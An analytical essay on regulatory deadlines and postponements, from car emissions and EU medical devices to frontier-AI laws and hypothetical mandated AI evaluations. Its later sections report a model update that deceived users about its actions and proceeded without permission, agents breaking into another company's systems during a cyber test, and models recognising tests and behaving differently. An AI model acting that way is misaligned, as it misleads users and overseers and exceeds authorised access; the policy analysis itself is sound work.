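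*Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (Gordon and Hafer, 2014) offers an explanation for leniency other than capture. Agency staff answer to leaders appointed by elected politicians, who can change their goals or lose office. In Wallach's summary, the agency is more lenient under some administrations, especially Republican ones, and becomes stricter when an accident shocks the public. Gordon and Hafer call this "electorally sanctioned pro-business government".

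If the electoral explanation is right, leniency should change soon after an election or a disaster, even if industry lobbying stays the same. A captured agency should stay lenient under both parties. The American postponements of 2017 and 2025 fit the electoral explanation fairly well, because they began within months of a change of president and covered many industries at once.

But the two explanations overlap. An industry can help elect a president and then supply his appointees, so the staff report's complaint about top positions fits either one. Carpenter and Moss accept that deregulation that voters support is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency on its own. Still, a vote for a president who promises less regulation is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about the compliance date for child seats.

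The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Wallach points out that the capture account implies more public-spirited regulators could prevent accidents. But if the leniency comes from elected politicians, replacing the agency's staff will change little while the same politicians are in charge.

### The EU's extension for medical devices

The EU's 2023 deadline extension for medical devices shows that a delay can have a well-documented cause and still leave doubts about the industry's conduct. A regulation of April 2017 tightened the rules for devices from hip implants to sterile instruments. It applied from May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old rules could stay on sale until 26 May 2024, by which time their manufacturers needed a new certificate from a *notified body*, an assessor approved to check products against EU law.

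In January 2023 the European Commission proposed an extension because it expected too few devices to be ready. It had approved figures from the assessors rather than the manufacturers:

| Medical devices under the new EU rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved assessors | 36 |
| Organisations still seeking approval as assessors | 26 |
| Manufacturers' applications by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates by October 2022 | 1,990 |
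| Forecast of new certificates by May 2024 | about 7,000 |
| Old certificates expiring from January 2023 to May 2024 | 21,376 |

At that rate, the assessors would have issued only about one new certificate for every three that were about to expire. The EU could not quickly add more assessors, since approving one took 842 days on average. Without an extension, manufacturers would have had to stop supplying many devices that hospitals were using. Health professionals were already reporting an imminent risk of shortages.

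However, manufacturers had also waited. More than five years after the regulation passed, they had filed only 38 applications for every 100 certificates about to expire. This comparison is rough because some applications covered new devices, and companies planned to replace some of the old ones. But assessors had also refused nearly 37% of applications as incomplete, according to December 2021 data reported by Medilink Midlands, a British life-sciences organisation. In April 2022, three quarters of assessors said that more than half of the applications they received were incomplete.

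Officials knew about the problem. In June 2022, the coordination group of national governments (MDCG) published its *Notice to manufacturers to ensure timely compliance with MDR requirements*. In August, it published *Transition to the MDR and IVDR*, on the shortage of assessors. According to the Commission, the second paper listed 19 measures that didn't require a change in the law, and governments had carried out several of them before the Commission proposed the extension.

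The shortage of assessors and manufacturers' delays in applying probably made each other worse. Incomplete applications take up assessors' time, and assessors have little reason to hire staff for applications that haven't arrived. Manufacturers, in turn, could not apply to an assessor that was still awaiting approval. Even if every manufacturer had applied early, the assessors might not have finished in time, and more assessors could not have certified manufacturers that had not applied.

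In August 2023, the assessors' association, Team-NB (2023), wrote that many manufacturers were still not applying in time, and that regulators sometimes published guidance so late that assessors had to keep retraining their staff. Assessors have an interest in blaming others, but Team-NB also said that assessors could finish all the remaining work within the extension, which makes it harder for them to cite a lack of time as an excuse later.

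The EU adopted the extension in March 2023. According to DQS, a certification company, the new deadlines are the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The Commission had proposed the earlier deadline for riskier devices to balance patient safety against assessors' limited capacity.

Under the proposal, manufacturers who wanted the extra time had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with an assessor by 26 September. The device had to keep meeting the old rules, without significant design changes or unacceptable risks. BSI, one of the assessors, explains that the final conditions were also meant to ensure that manufacturers had taken steps towards meeting the new rules.

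These conditions excluded manufacturers who never applied but were lenient toward those who applied late. A company that had done nothing by January 2023 had 16 months to apply, and could then get as much extra time as one that had applied in 2021. Companies that already had their new certificates got nothing for having paid for them earlier. This is the weakness Kleit identified, although the application deadline limited it.

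The Commission also proposed to abolish a separate deadline for selling devices already in the supply chain, so that safe devices would not be thrown away. This aim is reasonable, but it has little to do with the number of assessors. The European Commission's *Q&A on practical aspects related to the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2023/607* (2023) shows that the final law abolished the deadline.

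### Six questions about a postponement

An analyst can seldom observe an industry's intentions but can often find out who asked for a delay, what evidence they had, how firms used the original compliance period, and on what terms they got more time.

It is easy to find out who asked for a delay, but this is weak evidence of capture, because firms ask for justified delays as readily as unjustified ones. They may be the first to know that they can't meet a deadline. In the formal model from *Regulatory capture and quality*, an industry's efforts to influence a regulator can pull policy in the industry's direction and also produce information that improves the policy. A request deserves more weight if it comes from someone the delay would hurt, as the catalyst suppliers' warnings did in 1973.

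The evidence for a delay is more convincing if it comes from people who don't gain from the delay and if outsiders can check it. In *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* (2013), Livermore and Revesz argue that an agency that adjusts its figures to please an industry is more likely to be caught if its cost–benefit analysis is published. The Commission published no new impact assessment with its medical-device proposal and held no broad public consultation, because it considered the matter urgent. The count of certificates was good evidence of a shortage, but nobody had estimated how much harm the old devices would do during the extra years.

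The most useful question is whether firms used the time they already had, because the answer distinguishes an industry that needs help from one that expects it. Equipment orders, test results and application dates are better evidence than a company's claim to have worked hard. An analyst also has to allow for obstacles that firms could not remove, such as a lack of assessors or an unfinished standard.

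If some firms comply on time, the rule is feasible at least for their products, but that doesn't prove every firm could have complied. Honda met the 1975 emissions limits with an engine that American factories could not switch to in time. A delay also affects competition, because the early firms have already paid for something their rivals can now put off.

Requiring firms to meet interim duties during a delay reduces both the harm it causes and what the firms gain from it. An industry that controlled its regulator would have little reason to accept costly duties, although it might welcome mild ones to make the delay look responsible. A fixed new date leaves less to lobby over than a conditional one, but a legislature can move it again, so a judgment based on the date may change with time.

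| | US car emissions, 1973 | US train braking, 2015 | EU medical devices, 2023 | EU high-risk AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Vehicle makers | Railways; the administration wanted case-by-case extensions | Industry, assessors, health professionals, patients, Parliament and national governments | Company heads and a trade association; Mario Draghi also urged a pause |
| Was there independent evidence? | Yes: warnings from two catalyst suppliers, forecasts by EPA staff | Yes: GAO, the radio regulator, Amtrak's inspector general | Mostly: assessors' counts, health professionals' reports | Partly: standards, guidelines and supervisors were demonstrably late |
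| Had firms used their time? | GM largely, Chrysler much less | Large freight railways largely, many commuter railways much less | Some had; many applications were missing or incomplete | Unclear |
| Did some comply in time? | Honda and Mazda passed early tests | 5 of 29 railways expected to on their own tracks | Yes, for the devices behind 1,990 certificates | Unclear |
| Did interim duties apply? | Yes: weaker limits, stricter in California | Yes: milestones and progress reports | Yes: the old safety rules and a deadline for applying | No new high-risk duties, but existing product laws still applied |
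| Was the new date fixed? | Yes, but Congress and EPA later moved it | Yes, with two more years on conditions; Congress granted no more | Yes: end of 2027 or 2028 | Yes: December 2027 or August 2028 |

Counting the favourable answers would be misleading, because some questions matter more than others and a postponement can be only partly justified.

The case for the first postponement for cars is fairly strong, given the suppliers' warnings and the interim limits. The later postponements look less justified because by then carmakers argued mainly about cost, but the record doesn't show how much their lobbying mattered.

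The evidence on train braking supports extra time for most railways, but the blanket extension that the largest freight companies preferred looks more like capture. Drafts or letters from the negotiations might show whether Congress chose the blanket extension to help those companies or because a single date was simpler to write into law.

The medical-device figures show that there was a shortage, but not how much of it manufacturers caused, because the Commission's totals combine companies that approached an assessor early with those that waited. To find out, one would need to know when each company first asked and how long it waited for an answer. A company that asked in 2019 and found no assessor available has a much better excuse than one that first asked in 2023.

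The EU's AI rules are the hardest case to judge. Neither the missing standards nor the companies' campaign for a delay shows whether suppliers would have been ready if the standards had arrived on time, and the suppliers' preparations are mostly recorded in their own files. The evidence may improve before December 2027. If the standards are finished well before then and suppliers still ask for more time, they will have to explain what they did with the 16 extra months.

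## Start dates in the laws on the most capable AI models

When the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI in July 2026, it did not change the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Those duties have applied since August 2025. In the United States, states have set the dates. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models since September 2025, with lead-in periods of 3 to 18 months.

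### The European dates

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

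These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may have withdrawn many of those models by then.

As with the high-risk rules, a supporting document was late. The Act called for a code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, by 2 May 2025. Independent experts finished it on 10 July, 23 days before the compliance date. The company heads who asked for a two-year pause that month wanted it to cover general-purpose models too, but the Commission kept the date. It had a finished code, whereas it never had an equivalent document for the high-risk rules, and the year without fines gave providers time to adjust. A year without fines weakens a duty, but less than a postponement would, because providers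 who do nothing are already breaking the law.

### The dates in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and address them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

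The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Three months is very short compared with the compliance periods for cars or medical devices, but the law doesn't require any particular test or safety level, so nobody had to write a technical standard first. The legislature also noted that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily.

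New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that the audits start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country.

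The table counts lead-in periods from the signing of each law.

| Duty | Adoption | Compliance date | Lead-in, months | Existing models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: document general-purpose models, evaluate the most capable | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 14 (26 until fines) | Until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
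| California SB 53: framework, reports on new models | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 | In the framework; new report only after a substantial change | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: framework, reports on new models | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 12 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315: disclosure statement | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 6 | Included | $1,000 a day |
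| Illinois SB 315: framework and yearly audit | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 18 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord: internal controls, outside auditor | September 2026 | None (voluntary) | None | No legal duty | None |

The Illinois disclosure statement lists the developer's addresses, main owners and contacts, but contains nothing about safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It sets no separate start date for this duty, which suggests that the duty starts when the act takes effect in January 2027, but da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives 2028.

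The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. From January 2028, a developer has to hire an auditor each year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The public might therefore not see the first report until late 2028 or later.

The later date for the Illinois framework matters less, because California has required an almost identical one from large developers since January 2026. The audit is the main new duty, so the 18-month lead-in could deprive the public mainly of a year or more of outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

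Developers can also move some dates without lobbying anyone. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, from June 2027, outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the developer later prefers June 2028, California's law lets it amend the framework without an official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The final Illinois text has the same provision. The developer also describes in its framework how it decides when a changed model needs a new report. It can't make false statements about any of this.

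The American penalties are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, but a Californian fine of at most $1 million per violation. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general could harm the company's reputation. But the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to comply on time if compliance is expensive.

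### Which dates changed, and who asked

The Illinois audits were originally due to start a year earlier, and legislators added the extra year in less than three weeks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have started them on 1 January 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026), the Senate passed the bill on 21 May after four floor amendments, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May.

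Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information. The concerns came from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, the developer Anthropic and the organisation Secure AI. The article mentions the later date separately and doesn't name anyone who asked for it. Developers gained from the later date, but so did the emergency agency, which has to run the new system.

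Other changes made in those weeks strengthened the audits in some ways and weakened them in others. The final text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, and it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. A developer also can't make an auditor's payment depend on the result. These rules make the audits more credible, and finding auditors who qualify may take time. But under the May version, the state could have demanded an audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. Now developers can also black out trade secrets and material that might endanger cybersecurity or public safety. And auditors have to describe only "material deviations" instead of listing every instance of noncompliance they identify.

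New York postponed its law's start date after legislators had voted. The version they passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments moved the start to January 2027, about nine months later than under the original text. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that Hochul had proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. The industry may have wanted the later date among other changes, but the delay also gave the state time to set up an office to oversee the law.

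California came close to requiring audits from January 2026, two years before the Illinois date. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size rather than by how people used them.

Colorado has a different kind of AI law, which covers uses such as hiring and lending. It was due to apply from 1 February 2026. In May 2025 Governor Jared Polis, other Colorado politicians and business groups publicly asked for a delay until January 2027. The legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026 at a special session in August 2025. It is hard to tell whether the officials' requests mattered more than those of the companies that would benefit.

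### Federal overrides and voluntary schemes

A federal law that stopped states from enforcing their AI rules would work like a long postponement if Congress didn't replace those rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium of this kind. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state's law, but a court could suspend one while it hears a case. Skadden notes that Illinois acted despite the administration's strong opposition to state rules for AI developers.

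California and Illinois have both prepared for a federal law that replaces only part of theirs. A developer can comply with the state's law by following federal requirements that the state has recognised as equivalent. Illinois will recognise only federal rules that require similar independent audits, so developers could not avoid the audits by following a weaker federal reporting rule. This protection would fail if Congress overrode the state's law altogether.

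On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies carry it out, some may have outside auditors before Illinois requires them. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can delay the audit without breaking the law.

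California also approved two laws on outside assessment in September 2026. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework under which independent organisations will assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explains that most California laws start on 1 January of the following year unless the legislature chooses another date. The other law concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version covered only audits that another state law requires, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, and SB 53 does not require any audits. The two laws could still help California introduce mandatory audits later, because assessors would already be available. A lack of available assessors was one cause of the problems with the EU's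 medical-device rules.

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. British developers therefore have no compliance date, and anyone who wants to delay compliance does not need to ask for a postponement.

### Evidence on AI companies' influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Most worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen said that companies influenced policy by shaping the agenda, 13 by advocacy, ten by influencing academic research and nine by managing information. The interviews took place before any of the state laws in the table had passed. They show which kinds of capture a small group of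 experts perceived and feared, but can't show how often companies succeeded.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) instead studied written public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, all of which had led to some government response. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, leaving out very short ones and mass campaigns. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand.

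Tran and colleagues compared comments sent to agencies and found that, at equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. One might expect the opposite if companies were capturing agencies by flooding them with technical material. Commenters of every type cited their own work, but 38 organisations, including ten businesses and 13 civil society groups, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

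Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture information about AI through comments alone. This is reasonable, but their method could miss the volume of material that worried Wendy Wagner. They compared comments of equal length and removed attachments, so a company that submitted a short letter with a 300-page report would not stand out. They also counted trade associations separately from businesses. These associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, so some of the industry's evidence may reach agencies through them.

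They also call companies' demands for "evidence-based policymaking" a potential delay tactic, given how little evidence companies supply themselves. That inconsistency doesn't show that the companies wanted delay. The study didn't examine what commenters asked for or whether agencies acted on it, and it covers federal proposals, while the binding American dates in the table come from states. A list of who asked Illinois legislators for the extra year would be better evidence about capture of that deadline than thousands of citations.

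### Rules that favour large developers

Large developers might also seek demanding rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general law for this reason, and adds that rules written early can lock in existing designs because legislators have to guess how the technology will develop.

To protect smaller rivals, the state laws exempt developers with $500 million or less in revenue from the framework and audit duties. These developers still have to publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report serious incidents, but the laws add little to their costs. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but warned that their models might also become dangerous and need new legislation.

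Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold based on the model will cover more and more companies as training gets cheaper, including some that can't afford to comply. The revenue limit guards against this. California's technology department must also recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make any change.

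The Illinois audit rule favours established developers in one respect. Those that were already large when the governor signed the act have 18 months before the audits begin, while a company that first exceeds the revenue limit in 2028 or later has only 90 days. The disadvantage is modest because that company will have known about the law for years, but an expensive audit could come at a bad time for a company that is growing quickly.

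Some large developers have publicly supported mandates. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and da Costa reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill while an industry trade group opposed it. These companies may want to burden rivals, as the theory predicts, but they may also want similar rules in every state or think that the risks justify regulation. SB 53 required little extra work from developers that already published frameworks, and it made their large competitors publish them too. Those competitors are not the small firms that critics of entry barriers want to protect.

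Legal protection for certified companies could be a more valuable advantage. Ball proposes that developers who volunteer for certification by a private body should be protected from some lawsuits when customers misuse their models. The first version of SB 813 would have gone further by giving civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Protection this broad would encourage developers to accept outside checks without waiting for a compliance date. But if certification were expensive, large developers could more easily afford it, and smaller ones would still face the lawsuits.

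## How delay would work for mandatory AI evaluations and safety cases

The state laws on frontier models could take effect within months because developers choose their own tests. If a law instead required a particular AI evaluation, someone would first have to write the test, and developers could then ask for more time for the same reasons that carmakers and device makers gave.

### An invented timetable

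Suppose that in January 2027 a legislature orders developers to have every new frontier model tested, by the time it is released, for its ability to break into computer networks. An agency has 18 months to write the test standard and finishes on time, in July 2028. Developers then get a 12-month lead-in period. In the spring of 2029 they report a shortage of qualified evaluators, and the legislature grants one 12-month postponement. The duty starts in July 2030, 42 months after the vote.

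This would be quick compared with OSHA's workplace standards. But building methods change slowly, and frontier models don't.

Two published measures illustrate the difference. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of language models' capabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

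| Stage of the invented law | Months | Changes of leading model | Doublings of task length, 7 months each | Doublings of task length, 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard, to July 2028 | 18 | 11 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Lead-in period, to July 2029 | 12 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Postponement, to July 2030 | 12 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 6 | 10.5 |

Six doublings would make the tasks 64 times as long, and ten would make them about a thousand times as long. The tasks would become three to eight times as long during the postponement alone.

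This is only an illustration. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level, so the table extends the trend beyond what METR can reliably measure. Progress may slow down or speed up. Some models also lead for much longer than seven weeks (OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months), and a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. A model that can do longer tasks is also not always more dangerous. But even if the lead changed half as often and task length grew at half the rate, a rule written in January 2027 would apply to models about 13 changes of leader later, which could do tasks at least eight times as long.

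### Grounds for postponing the test

During the first 18 months, developers could argue, with good evidence, that testing is too immature for a binding standard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's evaluations had missed. Even well-funded tests can contain many mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

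Whether an unreliable test justifies a delay depends on the kind of errors it makes. If it often fails harmless models, developers lose sales for nothing and have a strong case for waiting. If it misses some dangerous models but catches others, using it is better than not testing, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. OpenAI kept evaluating its model after its evaluations failed. It paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

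The agency might also hand the drafting to a body that the companies control. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. These companies know more about testing their models than any agency does, so their help could speed up the work. But if the lead-in period began only when their body finished drafting, they would have some control over when they had to comply.

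Developers could also dispute the threshold at which a model needs testing or extra safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

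The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, newer models have fallen below 0.8, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. A legislator could not simply write 0.7 into law. OpenAI took its test data from its own internal code, and other developers use different data. Pachocki also acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. Either problem would give someone a reason to reopen the standard. The training-compute thresholds in existing laws are cruder than a perplexity limit but easier to check.

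OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgment. It proposes that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models. In this case, an unclear standard could delay developers rather than the rule, so they would have reason to argue that they had already met the standard.

The shortage of evaluators is the easiest problem to quantify. Suppose ten teams are qualified and each can test five models a year. If developers release 60 new models and major updates a year, 10 will be waiting for evaluation after the first year and 20 after the second. The developers could truthfully tell the legislature that they can't all comply. But evaluation companies have little reason to train more staff until they are sure the evaluation requirement will take effect, and a postponement makes them less sure.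 The EU had a similar problem with assessors of medical devices.

### Models that the rule would miss

The invented law covers only new models, so developers could keep selling anything released before July 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that a similar EU exemption for high-risk AI gave companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems before the new compliance date, because those systems would face the most duties (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). This was a prediction, but American truck buyers did buy early to get ahead of the 2007 engine standard.

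A rush of this kind should matter less for frontier models than for trucks or coal boilers, because customers soon want something newer. But the exemption becomes valuable if it also covers updates. Suppose the law treats an update as a new model only if it adds at least 30% to the computing used in training. A developer that adds 25% three times will have used almost twice the original amount without needing a test. To prevent this, the law could compare each update with the last version that evaluators tested, or with the version on sale in July 2030 if they had tested none.

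Updates can also make a model less safe. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, judging by its number, was a minor revision of GPT-6 Astra. Zvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the new version deceived users more often about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. If the invented law defined updates broadly, it would not have required anyone to test GPT-6.1 Astra.

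The law also allows developers to wait until release before testing. A developer that isn't ready can keep using its model internally, which in effect lets it choose its own compliance date. The public could be at risk in the meantime. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this incident to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

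OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law. The framework covers models the company has released to outsiders, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's practice has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring for every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. But the company adopted these controls itself and can change them.

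### Tests that are out of date before they apply

The best argument for waiting is that a test fixed in law may be useless by the time it binds anyone. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer tell the best models apart. The tier had lasted 14 months. If the agency in the invented timetable had chosen a test in January 2027 that lasted equally long, models would have saturated it by March 2028, four months before the agency published the standard and 28 months before the duty began.

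Researchers replace tests quickly for this reason. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in about two months the institute had added 22 tests to those it tracks. The best model had already scored 56% on a test released two weeks earlier, which consists of programming projects that can take a model weeks to complete.

A fixed test can also become misleading, because developers can train their models on similar tasks once the agency has published it. Models may also learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI wants its staff to track this behaviour, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the company's training guidelines.

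However, saturation does less damage to a safety test than to a ranking. If every new model can break into the practice network, evaluators can no longer tell which one is the most dangerous, but they still know that all of them need safeguards. Waiting for a durable test could also mean waiting indefinitely, since any test the agency chose in 2030 would become outdated just as fast.

The law could instead specify an outcome without specifying the test. It might require a developer to show that its model, with all its safeguards in place, will not give substantial help to someone attacking a computer network. Evaluators could then use the best tests available at the time, and the agency would not have to finish a standard before the duty began.

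*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops this idea into a full system. Legislators would set the outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. These regulators would compete to invent better methods, and the government would check their results and could refuse them a licence. Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. Governments are too slow to write technical rules, but if industry writes them, voters can't remove the people who decide how much risk is acceptable.

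Their plan works best where the government can count results. Their examples include fraudulent bank transactions and accidents involving driverless cars. Catastrophes caused by frontier models would be rare, so the government couldn't tell a good private regulator from a lax one by counting them. The companies would also choose which regulator to pay, and might prefer one that asked few questions. Clark works for the AI developer Anthropic, which such a law would cover.

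Developers can still argue that a duty defined by its outcome leaves them uncertain about how to comply. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules largely because the standards for meeting their broad duties weren't finished. Developers will have a fair complaint if they learn whether their evidence was good enough only when they are fined, so an outcome-based duty needs to include some way for them to find out in advance.

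### When the product has to wait

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. If the law only requires a safety case by a compliance date, developers who aren't ready will ask for a later date, as with any other rule. But if a developer needs an official to accept its safety case before it can proceed, a delay in acceptance also delays the developer.

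Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $300 million a month and would have to spend $60 million on the evidence for its safety case. If the law sets only a compliance date, postponing that date by 12 months lets the developer earn $3.6 billion from the model before it has to produce the evidence. If the law instead requires approval before the model can be sold, the developer loses $300 million for each month it lacks adequate evidence. It then has good reason to pay for better tests and help train evaluators, since complaining that the tests are immature would only weaken its own application.

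OpenAI put itself in a similar position in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended, and accepted significant costs and delays to its research. But the company itself decided when it had enough evidence to continue.

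Delay can still weaken an approval requirement. Legislators can postpone its start date. The requirement also has little effect if products can stay on sale while they await a decision, as e-cigarettes did for years in the United States even though the law required FDA review. An understaffed regulator would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones, and developers would then lobby for easier approval or for automatic approval when the regulator misses a deadline.

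### The British offshore rules

Britain introduced safety cases for a whole industry at once after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen reported in November 1990. According to later guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, the inquiry's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should have to prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance.

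The government adopted *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* two years later, with separate dates for the industry's work and the regulator's.

| Date | What happened under the regulations |
|---|---|
| 16 November 1992 | The government made the regulations |
| 31 May 1993 | Most of them took effect |
| 30 November 1993 | Last day for operators of existing installations to submit a safety case |
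| 30 November 1995 | Last day to operate an existing installation without an accepted safety case |

The lead-in period lasted three years, longer than the 30 months that the invented AI law would take without its postponement, but operators had to finish their share of the work in the first 12 months. Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* (1992) quotes Tony Barrell, head of HSE's offshore division, as saying that the last two years were "not meant to allow for late submissions". HSE needed that time to assess the documents and agree on improvements. If a company submitted late, HSE might not finish in time, and the company would then have to stop operating.

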